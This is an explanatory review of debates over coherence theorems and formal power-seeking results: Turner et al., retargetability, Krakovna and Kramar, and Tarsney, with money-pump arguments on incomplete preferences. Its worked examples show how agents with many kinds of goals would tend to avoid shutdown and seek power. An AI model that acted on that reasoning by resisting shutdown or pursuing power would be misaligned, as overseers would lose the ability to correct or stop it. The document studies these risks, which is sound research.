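John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, also thinks the variety of results is the real justification for expected utility, but he is less satisfied with the existing theorems. He sees financial markets as a warning sign, because an idealised market wastes no resources but generally does not behave like any single expected utility maximiser. He suspects nobody has found the right theorem yet.

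### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Thornley's reasoning would let someone deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting. Another commenter made much the same comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn individual preferences into one collective ranking. He proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. These include that no single voter dictates the result, and that if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks above the other in the collective ranking.

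People do dispute the conditions of the voting theorems. Habryka later said he chose the example because he thinks the theorems do have gaps, for instance with procedures that use lotteries. He argued that a critic should describe those gaps, and that denying the theorems exist and accusing everyone who cites them of an error would be unproductive.

Nuño Sempere, who had praised Thornley's post, replied in the EJT thread that the imagined critic of voting theorems would be partly right. Arrow's theorem does not cover approval voting, in which people tick every candidate they find acceptable without ranking them. If someone cited the theorem to predict that important elections must go badly, it would be sensible to ask whether approval voting does better. Sempere admitted that the analogy was imperfect, because approval voting is known to work decently and nobody has a comparable example of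 a friendly AI.

Approval voting also shows how somebody could overcorrect, by learning that Arrow's theorem does not cover it and wrongly concluding that it has no awkward trade-offs. Suppose you like Ana best, then Ben, then Carl. Ticking Ben as well as Ana helps to keep Carl out, but it might make Ben beat Ana. Your ballot may therefore depend on how you expect others to vote, a difficulty anyone can see without a theorem.

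Habryka seems to be right that a theorem with disputed conditions is still a theorem about its subject, but this is not enough to defend a prediction that relied on those conditions. Defending the prediction requires something like the example of Ana and Ben, which shows the problem in a case the theorem does not cover.

### Shah's position

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Thornley's post even though he had criticised the use of coherence arguments more than four years before Thornley did. In his view, anyone arguing for AI risk from coherence theorems must also explain why the AI would be goal-directed. But he thinks there are plausible arguments for this that do not use coherence. One, which he had published by early 2019, is the economic argument that goal-directed systems may be an efficient way for people to get what they want.

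Thornley and Shah agreed that the case for risk could survive, but they disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error. Shah argued that an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some of its assumptions, because many of them are built into the definitions of its terms, so readers should not treat each omission as a false claim. He thought it was fair to criticise a writer for leaving out an assumption that seriously limits where the theorem applies, and he would have liked writers to highlight the assumption that the AI has goals.

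Others in the discussion described an expectation about AI that does not require exact coherence. Habryka said it was easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that obeys the axioms except over one tiny matter that never comes up. No utility function would represent its preferences exactly, but it would be just as dangerous. Another participant in the EJT thread wrote that the standard prediction was only that AI systems would be too coherent in practice for people to rely on their incoherence to shut them down. A third wanted results that derive instrumental convergence directly from success in competition. With those, it would hardly matter whether AI systems satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This commenter thought a number of people in AI safety had treated theorems about rationality as if they were such results.

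Shah said that before he published his criticism he heard people misuse the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "all the time", and that this became less common afterwards. He also thought one well-known style of presentation often misled people, himself included, into believing that simple axioms implied AI risk. So even where a speaker meant a theorem as an illustration, some listeners took it as a proof. Those listeners were right to lower their confidence when they learned what the theorem assumed.

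### Documented cases of overcorrection

Clear written cases of people concluding that AI is safe because a theorem does not apply are hard to find. The best general testimony comes from Grace (2021), who reports in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* a common belief that Shah had broken the link between coherence and goal-directedness by observing that any behaviour maximises some utility function. She thinks his argument may show that a coherent agent without recognisable goals is possible, but that people often apply it too broadly, to what advanced AI will tend to be like. Wentworth made a similar complaint about Shah's readers.

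Neither of them names a person who made the mistake. Grace names Richard Ngo and Eric Drexler as making arguments similar to Shah's, but someone can criticise an inference without denying its conclusion. Her testimony is good evidence that some people had the misunderstanding, but it doesn't show how many did or how much it changed their view of the risk.

A related case is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post in which the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned how much weight people should give Yudkowsky's predictions. His examples of Yudkowsky's mistakes included coherence arguments. After comments from Shah and Habryka, Garfinkel wrote that there might be a more charitable reading of those arguments, and that he would either add caveats to the example or drop it. He was judging Yudkowsky's reliability, however, and still thought there was a plausible case that misaligned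 AI poses a substantial existential risk.

Nora Belrose came closer in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which links to Thornley's post. The essay lists the idea that AI systems will be rigid utility maximisers among the "actively misleading" products of early safety research. That verdict is stronger than "unproved", and Thornley's findings about the theorems would not justify it by themselves. But Belrose had other reasons for optimism, including an argument that developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network. Those reasons need their own assessment, so it would be unfair to call the essay a clear case of overcorrection.

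A more careful position was also in print by then. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states that these arguments do not imply that advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed, but do appear to suggest some pressure in that direction. Overcorrection may be more common in conversation than in writing, where people tend to choose their words more carefully and critics can reply.

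### Calling a theorem an illustration after it fails

The opposite mistake is to present a theorem as proof until somebody objects, then call it an illustration. A person who does this never has to lower their confidence, even if the theorem turns out not to apply. Their statements from before the objection are therefore better evidence of the theorem's role in the argument than their later ones.

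Yudkowsky's earlier statements give this view mixed support. In conversations with Ngo published in 2021, he treated the theorems partly as exercises. He suggested that people could learn the idea of utility by working through a few dozen examples of how to pump money from an agent, given its choices. He wanted them to see which structures of thought make an agent effective, and complained that they fixed on the formalism. This is close to the illustration view, and it predates Thornley's post, so he did not invent it in reply. Yet in the same conversations he cited "a dozen mathematical spotlights" as a reason to believe there is only one such structure. Anyone who uses the theorems as evidence in this way has to treat that evidence as weaker when they turn out to share a doubtful assumption.

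Kosoy's version avoids this problem only if she applies it consistently. She called the theorems moderate evidence, so a serious fault in them should lower her confidence a little, even if most of her reasons don't depend on them. Omohundro can less easily use the same defence, because he gave his derivation as the reason to expect machines to obey the axioms.

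## The view that the theorem can be replaced by a more general one

When a theorem's hypothesis is false, its defenders can also look for a weaker one that still yields the conclusion. The power-seeking theorems are a good test of this approach because researchers published several versions between 2019 and 2025, trying to cover agents and situations that earlier versions left out.

### The original theorem

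In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated whether the idea of power-seeking AI rests on more than a habit of imagining machines as people. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. At every step the agent receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

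The paper treats each reward function (each way of assigning rewards to states) as a possible goal, and defines the power of a state as the ability to achieve many different goals from there. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the total that an optimal agent would earn from state *s* under reward function *R*. Power is roughly the average of this quantity over many reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

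Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose we draw each state's reward at random, evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of that state. An agent that can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

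To predict behaviour, Turner and colleagues also needed a claim about what most reward functions favour. There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" has no obvious meaning unless we specify how likely each one is. They avoided this problem by comparing each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. In their sense, most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second.

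Suppose an agent must either shut down or enter a room. Shutdown is a single end state. The room leads to two end states, A and B, and the agent can pick either. Only the reward of the state where it ends up matters, and the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Room |
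| 5 | 0 | 10 | Room |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Room |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Room |

Shutdown is best in two cases and the room in four. We can also work this out without the table. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's or B's moves the highest reward into the room. These swaps never produce the same assignment twice, so each assignment in which shutdown is best corresponds to two in which the room is best. If the room had 999 end states, all with different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one of every thousand assignments.

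Many models represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, as in this example. Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one such state when others are available. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a player who runs into the nearest ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though hardly any resemble the game's own scoring.

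An example in the paper's appendix shows that the result isn't true simply because the paper defines power as something useful. One action leads to a position where the agent can reach three end states, and another leads to a position where it can reach only two of those three. With random rewards, the first position has power 3/4 and the second 2/3. Yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the first position is a detour unless the best end state is the one that can be reached only from there. Whether optimal agents seek power therefore depends on how the environment is laid out.

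### The hypotheses under attack

Critics concentrated on three of the theorem's assumptions, including optimality and full observability. Real systems are rarely optimal. Full observability means that the agent always knows exactly which state it is in. A household robot doesn't, because it cannot see through walls or know what its owner is thinking.

The remaining hypothesis, about the structure of the environment, is that the larger set of possible futures contains an exact copy of the smaller one, as the room contains end states that can trade places with shutdown. The copy may not be exact if random disturbances affect some futures and not others. One online critic argued that the theorems also don't apply to states where the agent can undo its action, and complained that readers had to understand about twenty definitions to find out what the paper had proved.

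Turner and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They wrote that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that irregular randomness makes the matching condition hard to satisfy. They said their results did not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, but they expected the main conclusions to generalise. The later theorems can be seen as attempts to justify this conjecture.

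They also warned against treating the count of permutations as a probability. In the table, four of the six assignments favour the room, but a real agent has a 4/6 chance of entering it only if all six are equally likely. Developers try to choose good rewards, so some assignments are much more likely than others. This is one of Thorstad's main objections.

### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

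Richard Ngo made a deeper criticism in an online discussion with Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author. He thought it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all, because in anything like the real world they would be impossibly complex and take infinite computing power to find. He compared optimal policies in small models to a cheat sheet that supplies the right answer for every situation, whereas a skilled agent has to work answers out. The two look similar in very simple cases, but he considered them different phenomena and worried that studying one would mislead people about the other. He also doubted that a theory of real agents had to start from optimal ones. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the computer game StarCraft but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it.

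Turner replied that optimal agents were a simplified model, like the spherical cow in the physicists' joke. A physicist can start with a spherical cow and then ask which features of real cows matter. Ngo answered that Turner had also given the cow infinite weight, so his model seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill but actually predicted that it would swallow the hill.

In his best reply, Turner imagined that the laws of physics would give godlike powers to any agent that performed some very convoluted series of actions. Nearly every optimal agent would perform it, but we should not expect a real agent to, because it would probably never discover it. Avoiding shutdown is different, because people can already see that an agent will achieve most goals better if it keeps running, and an agent more intelligent than people should be able to see this too. In the same way, Turner could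 not predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he could predict that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves.

That reply seems right about shutdown, but it no longer depends on optimality. It relies on the claim that the advantage of staying on is easy to find. No theorem about optimal policies could establish that, because an optimal agent finds every advantage, however obscure. The reply also doesn't address another of Ngo's points, that the goals agents learn in training may be nothing like a sample of all reward functions. For instance, training might produce agents that follow rules much more often than agents that plan towards outcomes.

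Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been right and that he had been "very wrong to disagree". He called this a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems offered some interesting insight into agents that plan using goals represented inside them.

Ngo objected most strongly to the optimality hypothesis, but he believed much the same conclusion as the risk argument for other reasons. His *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that many goals give an AI system a reason to seek power and that training would reinforce such goals.

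### Retargetability

The swapping argument works even if the agent does not choose the best state. It requires only that swapping the rewards changes the agent's choice. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, made this the new hypothesis. They consider any procedure that takes some parameter θ, such as a reward function, and brings about outcomes with certain probabilities. Let *S* be a small set of outcomes, such as shutdown, and *L* a larger set, such as the room's end states. The procedure is retargetable from *S* to *L* if some rearrangement of the parameter always turns a choice of *S* into a choice of *L*. If *n* different rearrangements do this, and never produce the same parameter twice, the procedure is *n*-retargetable. The theorem states that, among the permutations of any θ,

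$$\#\{\text{those favouring } L\} \;\geq\; n \times \#\{\text{those favouring } S\}$$

The proof is the one we used for the room, where *n* = 2. Each parameter that favours the small set yields *n* different parameters that favour the large one. This settles a question the 2019 paper left open, whether agents with many more options by one route would have a correspondingly stronger tendency to take it.

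Many kinds of suboptimal agent meet the condition. Some are more likely to choose better outcomes but don't always do so. Others take the best of a few randomly selected options. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. If "good enough" means a reward of at least 3, a satisficer facing the six assignments in the table always enters the room in the two where shutdown is worth 0. In the other four, shutdown and one of the room's end states are both good enough, so it is equally likely to choose either. No assignment makes it favour shutdown. Even an agent that tries to get the *lowest* reward enters the room in four of the six cases, because shutdown has the lowest reward in only two.

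These examples show that an agent can have the tendency without being optimal. They don't show that real agents have it, because retargetability is also a demanding hypothesis. An agent that always shuts down, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable. The same mathematics can also predict opposite behaviour, depending on whether the parameter assigns rewards to moves or to outcomes. Suppose a character in a game has five possible moves, and four of them kill it. If the parameter assigns rewards to the moves, most permutations of those rewards lead the character to its death. If it assigns rewards to the states the character might eventually reach, most permutations favour survival, because a living character can reach many more states.

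The more general theorem also assumes another form of competence. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is not the same as driving to a random destination. In Pac-Man, an agent that picks moves at random soon dies, while one that picks a final outcome at random and knows how to get there will usually have to survive first. The theorem covers the second kind of agent.

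They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that AI systems struggle to learn because it rarely awards points. The learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms could not make it collect them. A hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms could find a sword there, while the first room contains only a key. If the key is worth more, the trained agent may stay in the first room. If we swap the two rewards, it leaves to get the sword. Because it can explore, this algorithm is retargetable, unlike DQN.

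Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because people want methods that can teach a system many different tasks. This is plausible, and it explains why the failure of weak systems to seek power is poor evidence about strong ones. A system that cannot learn to prevent its own shutdown won't do so whatever its goal. But people might want a system that performs many tasks but only by acceptable means, and such a system could be retargetable towards many harmless outcomes but not towards dangerous ones. Turner and Tadepalli list systems whose decisions are not retargetable, and systems aligned with human interests, as cases where their results give no cause for concern.

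### Agents that have learned a goal

Replacing optimality did not answer Ngo's point about learned goals, which Krakovna and Kramar (2023) addressed in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, and they represent this goal as a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal.

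In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's experience equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the trained agent arrives in a new state where it can either shut down or carry on. From there it cannot reach any state that it visited in training. Changing the rewards of the states ahead therefore does not affect how well the goal fits the training data, so the swapping argument applies to them. Suppose shutdown is optimal under some compatible goal, and consider a state that the agent could visit repeatedly if it carried on. Let *V* be the expected number of visits to this state, with later visits discounted. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward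 is negative and that γ is high enough to make *V* greater than 1. Since shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least *V* times the reward of the other state, so it is the larger of the two. If we swap the rewards, the agent can collect the larger one repeatedly by carrying on, and shutdown is no longer optimal.

The discount rate can determine whether the agent gains from the swap. If the agent visits the state on every second step, starting with the second, then $V = \gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots$, which is about 4.7 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.67 when γ is 0.5. With γ at 0.5, the agent cares so little about the future that it may not gain.

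If there are *n* states of this kind, the theorem implies that the agent avoids shutdown under a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals. With nine such states, the fraction is 90 per cent. Krakovna and Kramar turn this into a prediction by assuming that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. This is probably the least realistic of the simplifying assumptions they list.

For example, infinitely many rules would label all of an image classifier's training photographs correctly, and most of them would label new photographs more or less arbitrarily. If training picked one of these rules at random, classifiers would be useless on new photographs, but in practice they often do well. Training is evidently more likely to produce some rules than others, and the same may be true of goals. The CoinRun agent learned a simple, recognisable goal, though not the one its developers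 intended. To predict whether a trained system will resist shutdown, we need to know which goals training is likely to produce, and we can't learn that by counting the goals compatible with its training.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem also reintroduces the assumption of optimality, since it applies the retargetability result to an agent that acts optimally for the goal it has learned. They improved on the 2019 paper by asking which goals are compatible with training, but they did not do this for the full range of imperfect agents that Turner and Tadepalli considered.

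### Tarsney's version

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney sought a result that did not depend on reinforcement learning. He was responding partly to Thorstad and to another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who had both questioned whether power is a convergent goal. Tarsney replaced Markov decision processes with decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each path through a tree ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. At any point in the tree, each strategy the agent could follow from there gives it a lottery over these outcomes. The agent may also choose between strategies at random.

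Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance about its goals, he draws its utility function from a probability distribution that satisfies three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, so it doesn't favour any outcome over another in advance. It is regular, so it doesn't rule out any range of utility functions. It also assigns zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally. Tarsney calls the result a random agent, which breaks ties at random.

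He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose a relation, such as "gives more power than", ranks one situation above another, and a random agent must choose between them. The relation is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one, and strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one. It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked situation with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

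There are several ways to say that situation *X* gives an agent more power than situation *Y*. Tarsney's first four propositions cover one each:

| Sense in which *X* gives more power than *Y* | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: *X* offers every lottery that *Y* does, and others | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority: every lottery in *Y* lies inside the range that *X* offers, away from its edge | Absolute |
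| Permuted inclusion: as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority: as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Strict, not absolute |

In the inclusion case, *X* offers every lottery in *Y* and at least one more, so the agent can't do worse in *X*. Since the agent can mix its strategies, the lotteries in *Y* form a region without dents or holes. A flat boundary can separate such a region from any point outside it, so for any extra lottery in *X*, some utility function gives it a higher value than every lottery in *Y*. The same is true of slightly different utility functions, and regularity gives this whole group a positive probability. A random agent therefore sometimes strictly prefers *X* and never strictly prefers *Y*. Convergence isn't absolute, because some agents have no use for the extra lotteries and choose between *X* and *Y* at random.

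Interiority removes these ties. The best lottery that the agent could get in *Y* lies inside the range of *X*, so in *X* the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it values all outcomes equally, it can do strictly better than in *Y* by shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one. For example, if *Y* gives three outcomes an equal chance and *X* lets the agent move up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other, every agent that doesn't value the three outcomes equally would choose *X*.

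Relabelling allows comparisons between situations that offer different outcomes, like shutdown and the room. But the extra options in one situation may appeal only to agents that would have chosen it anyway. Tarsney's example has a single lottery in *Y*, giving outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In *X* the agent can have probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is the same lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. *X* therefore offers more after relabelling, but both of its lotteries give outcome 1 less probability than *Y* does and outcome 2 more. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses *Y*, and an agent with the opposite preference would have chosen *X* even without the extra lottery. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't change the odds that the agent chooses *X*.

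With permuted interiority, *X* offers improvements in every direction on a relabelled copy of *Y*. Some agents that would narrowly have preferred *Y* to the copy therefore prefer *X*, so more agents prefer *X* to *Y* than the reverse.

### Situations that no ranking covers

The fifth proposition limits what the others can be used to predict. Tarsney proves that no relation that ranks every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent. Suppose there are three outcomes and two situations. In the first situation, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving an equal chance of the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

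An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the other two prefers to eliminate the bad one. If it scores the bad outcome 0 and the others 1, it expects a utility of 1 that way and only 4/5 the other way. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers to raise its chances, which gives it 3/5 instead of 1/2. Both types of agent are compatible with knowing nothing about which outcomes the agent likes. If random agents mostly resemble the first type, the first situation is the more popular, and if they mostly resemble the second type, it is the other way round. (These two distributions are not quite regular, but regular ones can come as close to them as we like.)

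We can't rank situations by power in a way that predicts an agent's behaviour without knowing something about its goals. This is a serious restriction, because most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. The theorem about interiority is very strong where it applies, but an agent may hardly ever face a choice between two situations that it covers.

### When a nearly true hypothesis is good enough

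Tarsney defends these idealised results by comparing them to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in the 1960s. Good proved that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. The reason is similar to the one for inclusion, since an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't. Information is almost never free, because it takes some time to acquire, but the theorem still helps explain why people look things up before they decide.

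The theorem's usefulness in such cases depends on how large the benefit is compared with the cost the theorem ignores. Suppose a driver knows that one of two roads is blocked, and that taking the blocked one will add an hour to the trip. A two-minute phone call would reveal which one it is. If the driver has no idea, the call saves 30 minutes on average and is worth making. If the driver is already 98 per cent sure, it saves only 1.2 minutes on average and isn't worth making. The call is nearly free in both cases, but Good's conclusion carries over only to the first.

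The same test distinguishes between Tarsney's results. Under interiority, every agent with preferences gains something from having more power, so it would accept some small loss or risk to get it. Under inclusion, some agents gain nothing, and they would choose the less powerful situation to avoid even a tiny loss. Survival is at least close to a case of inclusion. A living agent can usually get roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it typically has many other options. How much an agent would give up to survive depends on how much it wants those other options.

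We can also apply the test to the matching condition in the 2019 theorem. If an agent in the room who chooses A accidentally ends up in B one time in a hundred, and vice versa, the room no longer contains an exact copy of shutdown, so the theorem does not apply. But with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the room is still best in four of the six assignments. For example, when A is worth 10 and B is worth 0, choosing A is worth 9.9 on average, compared with 5 for shutdown.

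If the rewards are instead 10, 9.99 and 0, shutdown wins whenever it is worth 10 or 9.99, because the room offers at most 9.9. Four assignments now favour shutdown and two favour the room, which reverses the earlier count. A one per cent departure from the hypothesis thus leaves the conclusion intact for widely spaced rewards but can overturn it when the top two are nearly equal. Someone who appeals to a nearly true hypothesis should therefore show that the benefit of staying on is larger than the error. That benefit could be very large for an AI system with a demanding goal and no other way to achieve it, but close to zero for one that has almost finished its task.

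### Near-absolute power

The benefit is largest when the agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an expected utility maximiser, whatever its goals. No real agent could have that much control, but Tarsney can show that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because an agent's expected utility changes only slightly when the lotteries available to it change slightly.

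If near-absolute power would let an agent bring about any outcome with 99 per cent probability, an agent that scores its best outcome 1 and its worst 0 would value that power at 0.99 or more. If it expects a score of 0.6 without it, it would accept up to about a 39 per cent risk of the worst outcome for a chance at such power, but only about 4 per cent if it already expects 0.95.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more if some AI systems will have a good chance of near-absolute power than if they will live in a world like ours. In our world, even the most powerful people are far from controlling everything, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. The disagreement about power-seeking is therefore partly about how capable AI systems will become relative to everyone else, which no theorem of this kind can settle.

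Gaining power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't always take it away from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept anyone's choice of toppings, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble randomly generated ones. If developers can reliably give AI systems goals that make them averse to seeking power, we can learn little from his results about how those systems will behave.

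Tarsney keeps the hypothesis that the agent maximises expected utility. He calls it a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the argument that optimisation will make it true. Part of his reasoning could survive without it. If we can represent an agent with preferential gaps by a set of utility functions, and all of them score one outcome above another, then under interiority the agent can improve on any lottery in the less powerful situation by shifting some probability from the worse outcome to the better. Every function in the set will score the new lottery higher. But we can't infer from this how the agent would treat its off switch. If the outcomes include whether somebody has pressed the switch, being switched off for certain gives zero probability to every outcome in which the agent stays on. That lottery lies on the edge of the range, where the argument does not apply, so an agent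 with a gap between being switched off and staying on could still leave the switch alone.

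## Does avoiding dominated choices make an agent maximise expected utility?

Tarsney's results about power, like most of the theorems before them, concern agents that maximise expected utility. The coherence argument was supposed to show that capable agents will do so, but the theorems cited for it assume complete preferences. Someone could still argue for completeness directly. If a preferential gap can make an agent lose something it cares about and gain nothing in return, a capable agent has a reason to close the gap, regardless of what von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed.

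### How to recognise a preferential gap

Thornley tests for a preferential gap by slightly improving one of the options. Someone who was indifferent between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would prefer the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but an owner with a preferential gap would still have no preference.

You can't tell the difference from a single choice, since an indifferent person and a person with a gap in their preferences might both toss a coin. The sweetening test can distinguish them only if we assume their preferences are transitive. Someone could be exactly indifferent between the egg and the album, and also between the egg with a dollar and the album, but prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. This person would give the same answers as the owner, but their preferences would be complete and intransitive.

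In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out when such answers reveal incomplete preferences. They suggest that the answers arguably raise a problem for rational choice only if the person's preferences are complete. The example fits this, because the person with complete preferences values the album exactly as much as each of two other things, but values one of those things more than the other. The person with a gap in their preferences hasn't judged the album equal to either.

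### The two-step money pump

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for preferential gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his 2022 book. Call the egg with a dollar A, the album B, and the egg alone A−. The owner has A, and a trader offers B for it. The owner has no preference between the two, so they may accept. The trader then offers A− for B, and the owner may accept for the same reason. They end up with A− when they could have kept A, which they prefer. This can happen even if they knew about both offers from the start.

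An indifferent owner would not lose the dollar this way. Someone who values the album exactly as much as the egg with a dollar must value the album more than the egg alone, so they would refuse the second swap.

Someone with no preference between two things has no more reason to accept a swap than to refuse it, so the trader can't count on collecting the dollar. The traveller in Omohundro's example, who drove in circles round San Francisco Bay, had a reason to keep driving because they preferred each destination to the last. The owner of the egg, by contrast, can keep A, or swap once and stop at B, without going against any preference. Thornley calls such a pump non-forcing. To show that the owner *will* lose the dollar, we need a rule for what they do when they have no preference, and "accept every swap" is only one possible rule.

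Thornley suggests a different rule, under which the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B therefore refuses A−, which it likes less than A. Since it has no preference between B and A−, refusing leaves it no worse off by its own standards.

He also proves that, under certain assumptions, this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. The agent's strict preferences must be transitive, and it must know in advance what trades are coming. It must also use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices before making earlier ones. Suppose it can take X now, or move on to a choice between Y and Z:

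1. The agent moves on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. If both were worse, it would foresee this and take X.
2. After moving on, it may not choose anything worse than X. Suppose Y is worse, so that it has to choose Z.
3. Choosing Z would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z.
4. In that case it would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and so X to Z by transitivity. Both Y and Z would then be worse than X, which contradicts the first step.

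One commenter thought that becoming indifferent would be better than following the policy, because an indifferent agent doesn't need to know what trades are coming. The owner of the egg can also avoid the pump without knowing this, as long as they remember that they gave up A. Foresight matters in other cases, such as when swapping the egg for the album would lead to an offer of the egg with *two* dollars. An indifferent owner who didn't foresee that offer could miss it too.

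Another commenter in the EJT thread raised a better objection, that the policy goes wrong when the options are risky. Suppose you turn down £50 for a lottery ticket with a 60 per cent chance of winning £100. The ticket loses, and a collector offers you £10 for it. Both £10 and nothing are worse than the £50 you turned down, so the policy forbids both selling the ticket and keeping it. A workable version has to compare whole plans, including what to do if the ticket loses.

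### Gustafsson's second pump

Gustafsson has an answer to the suggestion that the agent can just refuse A−. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he argues that rational agents must have complete preferences. His argument relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

After the first swap, the agent can no longer get A, so under this principle its earlier chance to keep A does not make choosing A− irrational. But making both swaps is irrational, because the agent ends up with A− when it could have had A. Gustafsson also assumes that any irrational sequence of choices contains at least one irrational choice. Since the second swap is not irrational, the first must be. He infers that an agent must keep A whenever the alternative leads to a choice between A− and B, and he uses this requirement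 to build a second pump, which forces an agent with a gap into a loss.

Separability has some appeal, because people often do badly by dwelling on the past. Someone who has paid to see a dull film shouldn't sit through it just because they paid. But that person stays despite preferring to leave. An agent can refuse A− without acting against any of its preferences, because it uses its memory only to choose between options it has no preference between.

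The coherence argument also needs a factual version of the principle, that advanced AI systems *will* ignore options they can no longer reach. According to the post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, Gustafsson assumes this even of his more far-sighted agents. An AI system that keeps a record of its trades could easily violate the principle, and would have a good reason to. A system with no record of its earlier trades could not follow Thornley's policy. Whether the pump threatens a particular system therefore depends partly on how its developers built it.

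### How the agent looks from outside

Charlie Steiner, another participant in the EJT thread, distinguished how an agent represents its preferences from how it appears to behave. An agent that has given up A for B and then refuses A− looks as if it prefers B to A−. Steiner thought that after enough such choices, the agent would look as if its preferences were complete.

Thornley agreed that this could happen once an agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, but he said it might take a very long time or never happen. The owner who turned down the egg with one dollar will refuse the egg alone. But if somebody later offers the egg with one dollar again, or with two, the owner may accept or refuse. They would have to turn down the egg with larger and larger sums before their behaviour showed no sign of a gap.

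Someone else argued that decision theory is only about outward behaviour, so it doesn't matter how the agent represents its preferences. Thornley replied with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money and will probably stop if it cares about the flavours, but it is getting what it wants if it cares about making that sequence of swaps. To predict what it will do next, we need to know what its preferences are about.

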